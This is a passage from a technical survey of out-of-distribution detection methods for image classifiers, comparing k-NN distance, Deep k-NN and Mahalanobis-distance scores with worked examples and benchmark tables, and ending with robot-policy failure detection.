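A short k-NN distance means a high local density. Draw a ball around z just large enough to hold k of the n stored vectors. It contains a share k/n of the data, and its volume is roughly c·r_k^(m−1), where m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Dividing the share by the volume gives the estimate

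p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1)).

With k and n fixed, the k-NN density estimate falls as the distance to the k-th nearest training example grows, so thresholding that distance is the same as thresholding the estimated density. KDE measures how much data lies in a neighbourhood of fixed width, which may be empty. The k-NN estimate instead widens the neighbourhood until it contains k training examples.

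Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier built from the estimated densities if OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of the training data. Near-OOD inputs violate this assumption because they cluster close to the training data. The theorem also doesn't cover the accuracy of the density estimate, for which Sun and colleagues cite an error bound containing the terms (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) and √(1/k). With 50 neighbours, 50,000 training images and 512 features, the first term is 0.987, and a million times more data would lower it only to 0.96. Evidence for the score therefore has to come from experiments.

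Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density also applies here, because stretching feature space along one direction can change which training examples are nearest. Features have an advantage over pixels because training shapes them to separate the classes, but that training does not account for classes the network has never seen.

### The first large tests

Sun and colleagues tested the score on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used validation data to choose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They used k = 50 for the CIFAR-10 network, which produced 512 features, and k = 1,000 for the ImageNet network, which produced 2,048. For CIFAR-10, the OOD images were house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. For ImageNet, they were plants, textures and two collections of scenes.

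The table gives percentages averaged over the OOD collections. "Missed" is the share of OOD images that go undetected, which is one minus the TNR at 95% TPR. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Contrastive training pulls together the feature vectors of images from the same class.

| Score | CIFAR-10, missed | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, missed | ImageNet, AUROC |
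|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.67 | 90.86 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
| Energy | 38.02 | 93.05 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.94 | 86.50 | 87.43 | 55.47 |
| k-NN distance | 29.15 | 94.55 | 54.68 | 84.37 |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 16.52 | 97.15 | 63.24 | 80.09 |
| k-NN, contrastive training | 11.07 | 97.93 | 38.47 | 90.91 |

The averages combine very different results on individual collections. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance beat k-NN on three of the five collections but did very badly on the other two. It missed 9.24% of house numbers, while k-NN missed 27.97%. On ImageNet with ordinary training, k-NN missed 10.90% of textures, while softmax confidence missed 68.00%. k-NN did slightly worse than softmax confidence on the other three collections together, so its lower average comes entirely from textures. Contrastive training accounts for much of the best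 ImageNet result, as it cut the share that k-NN missed from 54.68% to 38.47%.

Sun and colleagues also tested a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD. The k-NN score missed 38.83% of them and Mahalanobis distance missed 45.50%. Both miss rates are far higher than the same network's averages in the table.

### Later comparisons

In more recent comparisons, k-NN distance again does better on far-OOD than on near-OOD images. Many of these comparisons use the groups defined in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared benchmark whose near-OOD collections for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO. With a standard ImageNet network, *OODD* (2025) reports that k-NN has a slightly higher far-OOD AUROC than the energy score (90.18% against 89.47%) but a lower near-OOD AUROC (71.10% against 75.89%). On the same OOD collections, *RankOOD* (2025) reports that k-NN missed fewer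 far-OOD images than softmax confidence (27.27% against 35.43%) but more near-OOD images (60.18% against 54.82%).

*COMBOOD* (2026) instead states that k-NN has the best OpenOOD results among methods that work on an already trained network, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The ImageNet figures above do not support this as a general rule. *COMBOOD* also cites an earlier comparison in which no method was best on every dataset.

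Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the near-OOD weakness with a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. Its feature vector may fall in the narrow gap between the two classes, close to training examples of both. The k-NN distance is then small, while the classifier's confidence is low because the decision boundary runs through the gap. Far from the data the roles reverse, with high confidence and a large k-NN distance. Park and colleagues therefore multiply the two kinds of evidence:

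S(x) = S_base(x) · (1/k) · Σ s_i · cos(z_i, z).

Here S_base is a confidence score such as energy, s_i is the confidence for stored example i, and the sum runs over the k examples with the largest products s_i · cos(z_i, z). A high S means the input looks familiar. On RegNet, one of four ImageNet networks tested, the combination missed 16.53% of OOD images, compared with 24.73% for energy alone and 31.26% for k-NN alone.

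Park and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the claim that k-NN is better than Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on all four networks. On a ResNet-50, it scored 90.93% against 90.19% for k-NN, whereas Sun and colleagues had measured 55.47% for Mahalanobis distance on the same architecture. On a vision transformer, Sun and colleagues found k-NN better on every OOD collection, while Park and colleagues found Mahalanobis distance better on average. The two groups did not use identical trained networks or OOD collections, so the ranking evidently depends on such details. *MahaVar* (2026) tests a refined Mahalanobis score against k-NN and other baselines, and reports that the refined score did best on every near-OOD collection for ImageNet and on two of three far-OOD collections.

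The k-NN score did much worse in *MARVEL* (2026), a study of three medical image collections in which some classes are far rarer than others. Its AUROC was between 70% and 72%, while softmax confidence reached 85% to 92%. All the scores were computed on networks trained with *MARVEL*'s own method, which may suit classifier outputs better than distances.

Researchers have also applied k-NN to features from large general-purpose vision models. In one test with closely related classes, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that k-NN on features from DINOv2, a model trained on a large image collection without labels, missed 17.23% of OOD images. A method based on CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, missed 29.87%. However, *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution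 Detection* (2026) found that k-NN on DINOv2 features fails to detect corrupted images, because corruption hardly changes the features. This is useful if the classifier still labels those images correctly, but it is a defect if the purpose is to notice a broken camera.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

An older method uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the k training examples nearest to an input x at every layer of the network, not just the one before the output. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is called the nonconformity α(x, j), and a high value means that the training data give label j little support.

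To judge whether a count is unusually high, they compare it with counts for a calibration set, labelled images held out from training. The support for label j is

p_j(x) = share of calibration examples with nonconformity ≥ α(x, j).

The method predicts the label with the largest p_j and reports that p_j as the prediction's credibility. The paper defines confidence as one minus the second-largest p_j.

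Suppose a network has three layers and k = 5, and that 12 of an input's 15 neighbours are cats and 3 are dogs. The nonconformity is 3 for "cat" and 12 for "dog". If ten calibration images have nonconformities 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, three of them are at least 3 and none is at least 12. The method therefore predicts "cat" with a credibility of 30% and a confidence of 100%. The confidence is 100% because no calibration image has a nonconformity as high as that of any other label, but the credibility is only 30% because seven of the ten calibration images fit their labels better than this input fits "cat".

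Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images for networks trained on MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. Classification accuracy barely changed. On OOD images, average credibility was well below average softmax confidence:

| Training data | OOD images | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
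| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

These averages do not show that credibility separates OOD inputs better than softmax confidence, because credibility is also lower for many in-distribution images. On the SVHN test set, credibility spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas softmax confidence is nearly always above 0.8. Because of how credibility is calibrated, a threshold of 5% should wrongly flag at most about 5% of in-distribution images. But an average of 15% on CIFAR-10 means at least a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images score above 5% and would go undetected. Reporting the AUROC of both measures would have settled which one separates OOD inputs better.

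In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst (2019) treat neighbours from several classes as a sign of ambiguity and also use low credibility to detect OOD inputs. But an input can be OOD without being ambiguous. In the earlier cat-dog example, the input at (10, 0) is far beyond any dog in the training set, yet all its nearest neighbours are dogs. Their labels all agree, so only the distances, which Deep k-NN discards, would show that the input is unusual. Deep k-NN detects such an input only if its neighbours' labels disagree at some layer.

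Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction, produce disagreement between layers. In the early layers, their nearest training examples often still belong to the right class. Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own method by altering images until the first-layer features matched those of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of house numbers, although many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

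People can also inspect the neighbours. An ImageNet network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The photograph's ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, typically with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players, which suggests the ball contributed to the first prediction.

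### Neighbour density on ImageNet

Ramalho and Miranda tested three neighbour statistics on a network trained on ImageNet: the average distance to the nearest training examples, the same average over neighbours of the predicted class only, and the number of neighbours with the predicted label. Misclassified images were farther from their neighbours, and fewer of those neighbours had the predicted label. The researchers therefore trained a small second network to predict errors from the neighbours' features, their label agreement and the softmax confidence. They also used its output as an OOD score, although they had not trained it on OOD images.

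| AUROC, in % | Unseen ImageNet classes | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.8 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| Average neighbour distance | 81.6 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Neighbours' label agreement | 82.2 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.5 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Second network | 84.6 | 94.8 | 97.6 |

Average neighbour distance did not beat softmax confidence in any column. The second network beat it by 2.8 points on unseen ImageNet classes and by a point or less on the other collections. Ramalho and Miranda counted only correctly classified images as in-distribution, which probably favours softmax confidence, because the excluded images tend to have low confidence. Even so, their results, like those of Park and colleagues, suggest that distance is most useful when combined with the classifier's output.

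### Storage and search

Keeping every training example takes a lot of memory and computation. At four bytes per number, 1.2 million ImageNet feature vectors of length 2,048 take up about 10 gigabytes, while one centroid for each of the thousand classes would take up 8 megabytes. A plain search also compares each new input with every stored vector. Deep k-NN repeats this search at every layer, some of which have tens of thousands of activations, and Lehmann and Ebner criticise it as slow for this reason.

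Subsampling the training vectors removes most of the search time. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, lowered k from 1,000 to 10, and missed 54.32% of OOD images, compared with 54.68% for the full set. Processing an image took 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence, compared with 10.31 for the full set and 35.83 for Mahalanobis distance. The error rate changed little because the radius in the density formula depends on k/n, so reducing k and n by the same factor leaves the radius roughly the same. But 1% of ImageNet is only about ten images per class, and a sample from a less balanced dataset could miss a rare class entirely.

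Approximate search keeps all the vectors but examines only some of them, so it occasionally misses a true neighbour. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns vectors to buckets so that similar ones usually land in the same bucket, and then searched only the vectors that shared a bucket with the input. Sun and colleagues point to software that can search billions of images in milliseconds using approximate search, although they used exact search in their tests.

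### Normalisation, the choice of k and odd training examples

The k-NN score depends heavily on normalising the feature vectors. When Sun and colleagues skipped this step on the contrastively trained ImageNet network, the detector missed nearly all OOD images. In-distribution images tend to have longer feature vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is moderate. For example, two in-distribution vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 apart, but an OOD vector of length 2 at an angle of 80° to one of them is only 9.85 away from it, so the OOD vector is wrongly scored as closer. After normalisation the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, and the OOD vector is correctly scored as farther away. Normalisation discards the information in the vector's length, but the energy term in Park and colleagues' combined score can recover some of it.

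The best k varies with the data. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value is close to the number of training images in a class, so the score measures distance to most of a class more than to a few similar images. Ramalho and Miranda found that their second network depended strongly on k when its only input was the neighbours, but hardly at all once it also received the softmax confidence.

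A large k protects against isolated training examples. With k = 1, a single corrupted image in the training set makes everything near it look familiar, like the vector at 90° in the circle example. With k = 50, it would take about fifty such images close together. But a large k also penalises rare classes. If a class has only 20 training images, the fifty nearest neighbours of even a typical member must include images from other classes, which raises its score. This may have contributed to the poor results in *MARVEL*. Park and colleagues instead give less weight to stored examples on which the classifier has low confidence. This reduces the effect of outliers without a large k, but it could also discount rare classes that the network has learned poorly.

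Mislabelled training examples matter less for the plain k-NN score, because it ignores labels once the network has been trained. In Deep k-NN, each wrong label among the 75 neighbours per layer changes the count by one. Deep k-NN can also help find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images that received high credibility for a label other than their own, and the examples they show are either mislabelled or ambiguous.

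### Distances in high dimensions

The distances between random points become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows, which made KDE on pixels unworkable. Feature vectors have fewer dimensions than images, but 512 are still enough to cause the problem. If two points have 512 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 2 · 512 = 1,024, with a standard deviation of 2·√(2 · 512) = 64. The distance is therefore about √1,024 = 32, with a standard deviation of about 64/(2 · 32) = 1.

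Among 50,000 such training points, the nearest one to a new point is about 28.4 away, not much closer than a typical one at 32. If the new point has a value of 5 in one coordinate, where values beyond 4 are already extremely rare, its nearest neighbour is about 28.7 away. This increase of 0.3 is smaller than the ordinary variation between in-distribution points, which is about 0.5, so an obviously abnormal value would hardly change the k-NN score. Normalising the vectors does not help, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly equally far apart, at 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

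This problem is milder for real features because their coordinates are not independent. A classifier with ten classes bases its probabilities on the differences between ten logits, and these differences depend on at most nine directions in feature space. Training puts little pressure on the network to spread images evenly over the other 503. Features also vary within classes, so the data may not occupy exactly nine directions, but they can occupy far fewer than the feature vector's 512 dimensions.

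Suppose the 512-dimensional vectors vary along only ten independent directions, with variance 1 in each. The typical distance between two points is then about 4.4, still with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest of 50,000 training points is only about 1.2 from a typical new point, so "near" and "far" are meaningful again. If an OOD input is displaced by 5 along one of the unused directions, its nearest neighbour is about √(1.2² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 away, and the score detects it easily. The score can still miss an OOD input if feature collapse places it among the training data.

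## Distance to the nearest class centroid

A centroid score uses one average feature vector per class instead of the stored training examples and measures how far an input lies from the nearest average. It works well if each class forms a compact cluster around its average, and most refinements deal with classes that do not.

### Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance

Let f be the feature vector of a new input x and μ_c the centroid of class c. The Euclidean and cosine scores are

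d_E(x) = min_c ‖f − μ_c‖,

d_cos(x) = min_c [1 − f·μ_c / (‖f‖·‖μ_c‖)],

where min_c selects the class with the smallest value. The Mahalanobis score also takes into account how much the training data vary in each direction:

d_M(x)² = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Here S is the covariance matrix of the features. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature around the class centroids, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. Most papers threshold the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.

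For example, a class might have its centroid at (0, 0), a variance of 9 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between the two features.

| Input | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9/9 = 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 | 4 |

Suppose a class has its centroid at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The input (3, 0) is one standard deviation from the centroid, which is ordinary, while (0, 2) is four away, which is rare. Mahalanobis distance accounts for the spread along each axis and therefore ranks (0, 2) as farther from the centroid, whereas Euclidean distance ranks (3, 0) as farther.

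Cosine distance is undefined here because a centroid at the origin has no direction. If all the points shift so that the centroid is at (10, 0), the two inputs become (13, 0) and (10, 2), with cosine distances of 0 and 0.019. If the centroid moves to (0, 10) instead, they become (3, 10) and (0, 12), with distances of 0.042 and 0. The ranking reverses even though the spread of the class is unchanged, because cosine distance depends only on the angle between the input and the centroid, measured from the origin.

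Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. If two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from a centroid at the origin, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because in the second input one feature is high while the other is low.

### The score as a Gaussian density

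The Mahalanobis score follows from a simple model of feature space, in which the feature vectors of each class have a Gaussian distribution with its own centroid but the same covariance matrix S. With m features, the density of class c at f is

p(f | c) = (2π)^(−m/2) · |S|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ d_c²),

where d_c² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to μ_c and |S| is the determinant of S. Taking logarithms gives

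log p(f | c) = constant − ½ d_c².

The constant is the same for every class because the classes share the covariance matrix S. The nearest centroid therefore belongs to the class with the highest density at f, and thresholding the distance is equivalent to thresholding that density. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the constants would differ, and the class with the nearest centroid would not always have the highest density.

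Under this model, the squared distance from an in-distribution input to its own centroid has a mean of m, the number of features, and a standard deviation of √(2m). For 512 features, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32. A deviation of five standard deviations in a single direction adds only about 25, so it is as easy to miss as with k-NN distance. The score increases much more when an input deviates in a direction in which the training data vary little. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, a displacement of 1 adds 10,000.

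### What the softmax cancels

The same model also yields the softmax, which explains why confidence and distance can disagree. Expanding the squared distance gives three terms:

d_c² = fᵀS⁻¹f − 2·μ_cᵀS⁻¹f + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given f is its share of the total density, weighted by how common the classes are. If β_c is the frequency of class c, then

P(c | f) = β_c · exp(−½ d_c²) / Σ_k β_k · exp(−½ d_k²).

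The term fᵀS⁻¹f contains no class index, so it contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every part of the denominator, and it cancels. What remains is

P(c | f) = exp(w_c·f + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k·f + b_k),

with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. This is a softmax over logits that are linear in f, the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

The cancelled term contains the information about absolute distance. It grows with the square of f, while the remaining terms grow at most linearly and only compare the classes with one another. For example, if the cat and dog classes are equally common and have centroids at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and variance 4 in each direction, the formula gives the classifier from the first section, in which the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by x₁.

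| Input | Confidence | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a typical dog | 88% | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 99.995% | 16 |
| (2, 100) | 88% | 2,500 |

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian features, because any factor common to all the class densities would also cancel in the derivation. Lee and colleagues, who based their detector on this connection, claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest centroid in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the centroids separate the known classes, but it is little evidence about the density far from the centroids, which matters for OOD detection.

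### The detector of Lee and colleagues

The detector works on a network already trained in the usual way. Lee and colleagues computed the centroids and shared covariance from the training images, then added two steps to the basic score.

The first step alters the input. It finds the nearest centroid, computes how the distance to it depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

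x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d_M(x)²).

The score is then the distance for the perturbed image x̂. The perturbation reduces each image's distance to the nearest centroid, using the same kind of gradient that an adversarial attack uses to cause a misclassification. This helps if the distance falls further for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, which has been found in experiments but does not follow from the Gaussian model.

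In the second step, the detector computes centroids, a covariance matrix and a distance at the end of each block of the network, then takes a weighted sum of the distances, with one weight per layer. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, distances from earlier layers often detected photographs of scenes better than distances from the last layer did.

The results below are for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. ODIN is the softmax-based detector of Liang and colleagues, which also perturbs the input.

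| Score | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Bare Mahalanobis score | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| With input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| With combined layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| With both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

Switching from softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance raised the true negative rate by 22 percentage points, and the two added steps raised it by another 42. Either step alone brought the rate above 91%, so their contributions largely overlap. Without both steps, Mahalanobis distance did far worse than ODIN.

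Lee and colleagues tuned both added steps on OOD data, which the bare score doesn't need. They chose ε from eleven candidate values and learned the layer weights by training a logistic regression to tell in-distribution images from OOD ones. The validation images came from the same collections as the test images, so the detector tested on house numbers had also been tuned on images of house numbers.

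They also tuned the detector on adversarial images, which anyone can generate without knowing what OOD inputs to expect. The TNR on house numbers then fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and for a network trained on CIFAR-100 it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Both results were still better than those for softmax confidence, which reached 20.3% on the CIFAR-100 network, but achieving the headline figure of 96.42% required knowing the OOD source in advance.

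Lee and colleagues applied the same score to adversarial images, tuning it on a simple attack and testing it on stronger ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 34-layer network, the AUROC was 93.90% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes to the image, and 78.06% for DeepFool. They also found that OOD detection still worked well with fewer training images or some random labels, and that a new class can be added to the classifier once its mean is known.

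### What a centroid discards

A centroid can lie where its class has no data. For example, if a class's feature vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin, their mean is the origin and their variance is 12.5 in every direction. Each training example then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/12.5 = 2, while an input at the empty centre has a distance of 0. The centre therefore scores as more familiar than every training example, and any threshold that accepts the training examples also accepts every point inside the circle.

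The k-NN distance distinguishes an input at the centre of the ring from one on the ring. With a thousand training examples on the ring, a new input on the ring is at most 0.02 from its nearest neighbour, while an input at the centre is 5 away from its nearest neighbour. Softmax confidence would not help, because a linear layer assigns each class a region without holes, so the centre gets the same label as the ring.

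A trained network is unlikely to arrange a class in a perfect ring, but a class may well form several separate clusters with a gap between them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) splits each class into clusters and summarises each cluster by a box, which records the smallest and largest value of every monitored activation. For each cluster of the predicted class, the method counts how many of an input's activations fall outside the box's limits, and the lowest count is the score. If a class did form a ring, eight boxes, each covering an eighth of it, would leave the centre outside all of them. The boxes take up much less storage than a full set of training vectors, but someone has to decide how finely to split the classes.

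Training may also reduce the problem. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class tend to contract towards their centroid, a pattern called neural collapse. *MahaVar* bases its analysis on this pattern. If the contraction were complete, replacing the vectors with their centroid would lose no information about the training data, but finite training rarely gets that far.

### Unreliable covariance estimates

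A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and one for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million. If there are fewer training examples than features, some directions show no variation, and the matrix has no inverse. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible 2,048-feature matrix for each class. Pooling all classes into one shared matrix solves this, but directions with very little variance still cause problems. If the estimated variance in such a direction is half the true value, deviations along it contribute twice as much to the squared distance as they should.

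One remedy is to add a constant C to each diagonal entry of the matrix. In the example with variances 9 and 0.25, C = 1 changes them to 10 and 1.25. The squared distances of (3, 0) and (0, 2) become 0.9 and 3.2 instead of 1 and 16, so the second input is still farther from the centroid, but by less. With C = 100 they are 0.083 and 0.040, and the first input is farther, as it is under Euclidean distance. Increasing C gradually moves the score from Mahalanobis towards Euclidean distance. *COMBOOD* tried a wide range of values on standardised features and found that C = 1 worked well on all its datasets.

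Another remedy is to drop the directions with little variance. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the training features vary most, and keep just enough of them to account for a chosen share of the variance. The covariance matrix within this smaller space always has an inverse, so Mahalanobis distance is well defined there.

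However, the dropped directions may be the ones that distinguish OOD inputs from the training data. An OOD input displaced by 5 along a direction in which the training data don't vary looks ordinary within the smaller space. Sjögren and Trygg's main score therefore measures the distance from the feature vector to the smaller space, which would be 5 for this input. This score misses inputs that lie in the smaller space but are far from every training example.

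### Unequal spread and feature length

A shared covariance matrix averages over classes, so it fits none of them if they differ in spread. Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, with variance 1 in one class and 9 in the other. The shared variance is 5. An input 4 away from the narrow class's centroid is four standard deviations out, but its squared distance divided by the shared variance is only 16/5 = 3.2. An ordinary member of the wide class, 6 away from its centroid (two standard deviations), gets 36/5 = 7.2 and is therefore rated as more unusual than the first input.

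Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that variation in the length of feature vectors is a major cause of such mismatches. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors of a class have about the same length, and their squared length is close to ‖μ_c‖² plus the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the features of SwinV2-B, an image network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The lengths varied far more than predicted, both between and within classes, and some vectors were much longer than expected under a Gaussian.

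Variation in the length of feature vectors distorts the score because short vectors look familiar. Unnormalised k-NN distance has the same problem. If one class has short feature vectors, its centroid is close to the origin, and so is any input that produces weak activations. For example, let two classes have centroids at (5, 0) and (0, 20) and a shared variance of 4. An input at (15, 15) has a squared distance, divided by the variance, of 62.5 from the nearer centroid. An input at (3, 3) has the same direction, halfway between those of the two centroids, but its scaled squared distance is only 3.25.

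Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, shorter feature vectors had smaller Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was OOD. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This effect explains why Mahalanobis distance sometimes misses plain black images, which any detector should catch. These images have little variation and produce weak activations, so their feature vectors lie near the origin.

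Mahalanobis++ addresses this by normalising the feature vectors to length 1, as the k-NN score does, before computing the centroids, covariance matrix and distances. In the example, the centroids move to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both inputs move to (0.71, 0.71), so they get the same score. Unlike cosine distance, the method still rescales each direction by its variance.

Normalisation also made the class spreads more alike. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, averaging the squared relative deviation over all directions and classes. For SwinV2-B, this average fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Normalisation improves the fit of the Gaussian model but cannot make it exact, because normalised vectors lie on a sphere.

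They tested the change on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections. The table gives the share of OOD images missed at 95% TPR, averaged over the collections.

| Network | Softmax confidence | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 55.9% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
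| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 46.5% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, and their feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts. This supports the explanation that normalisation helps by correcting feature lengths that do not fit the model. The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, for which the share of out-of-distribution inputs missed rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalisation also improved relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance, in 39 cases.

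Mahalanobis++ beat k-NN on all 44 networks, so part of k-NN's advantage over Mahalanobis distance in earlier tests may have come from the normalisation that Sun and colleagues applied to k-NN. Plain Mahalanobis distance remains unpredictable. It failed almost completely on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, although Sun and colleagues had found that contrastive training improved it on the same architecture.

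Mahalanobis distance still missed many images in hard cases after normalisation. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection, Mahalanobis++ with SwinV2-B missed 62.0% of images, compared with 81.4% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 47.8% for the energy score. The gains were clearer on synthetic noise and single-colour images. Plain Mahalanobis distance with SwinV2-B missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such collections, and Mahalanobis++ did so in none. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation reduced the average share missed from 52.5% to 44.1%, but it was still 72.9% for a small ResNet-18.

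### Combining centroid and neighbour distances

Centroids summarise the overall shape of the data and neighbours show its local detail, so the two kinds of distance may catch different inputs. *COMBOOD* adds them:

S(x) = −√n · log r_k(x) + log p_G(x),

where r_k is the k-NN distance, n is the number of features, and p_G is a Gaussian density based on a Mahalanobis distance with C = 1. A high S means the input looks familiar. The Gaussian has a single mean for the whole training set instead of one per class, so this is distance to one overall centroid.

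The k-NN part uses the normalised feature vector from the layer before the output. The Mahalanobis part uses only the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer. These values restore some of the information about magnitude that normalisation removes, and using only two per layer keeps the covariance matrix small.

| AUROC, in % | Mahalanobis part | k-NN part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
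| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 62.77 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 88.18 | 98.01 | 98.44 |

The sum beat k-NN alone in five of six groups, but usually by less than two points. The largest gain, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, came largely from house numbers, where the Mahalanobis part scored 98.78% and k-NN 84.15%. On handwritten digits, k-NN did better than the Mahalanobis part, and the sum scored 77.74%, compared with 82.36% for k-NN alone. Adding the parts without fitted weights requires no OOD data, but a weak part can then make the sum worse than the strong part alone. The near-OOD images for ImageNet did not come from SSB-hard or NINCO, so the 81.38% is not comparable with the near-OOD figures in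 the previous section.

### Detecting failures of robot policies

Mahalanobis distance does not require classes. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect when a robot is about to fail at a task. The robots run vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and output a short sequence of planned movements. Each planned movement has a feature vector just before the output layer.

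One method replaces class centroids with a mean and a covariance matrix for each position in the sequence, computed from the fine-tuning data. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over all positions, so a single unusual vector can be enough to flag an input. Using one mean for all positions made detection worse, perhaps because planning a distant movement requires different features from planning the next one.

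These models generate movements by gradually refining random noise, which also affects the features. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features from one fixed noise sample, so that differences in the score come from what the robot observes.

The detector combines the distance with a second check, which compares the movements the robot planned a moment ago with those it now plans for the same period. Large disagreement suggests that the robot is failing at its task. The detector raises an alarm if either measure exceeds its threshold, and neither requires recordings of failures.

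The alarms were graded on a large set of simulated tasks using two scores. One is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a detector catches every failure without false alarms. The other is a detection-time score between 0 and 1, which is lower when alarms are both early and precise.

| | X-VLA, precision-recall | X-VLA, time | π0.5, precision-recall | π0.5, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
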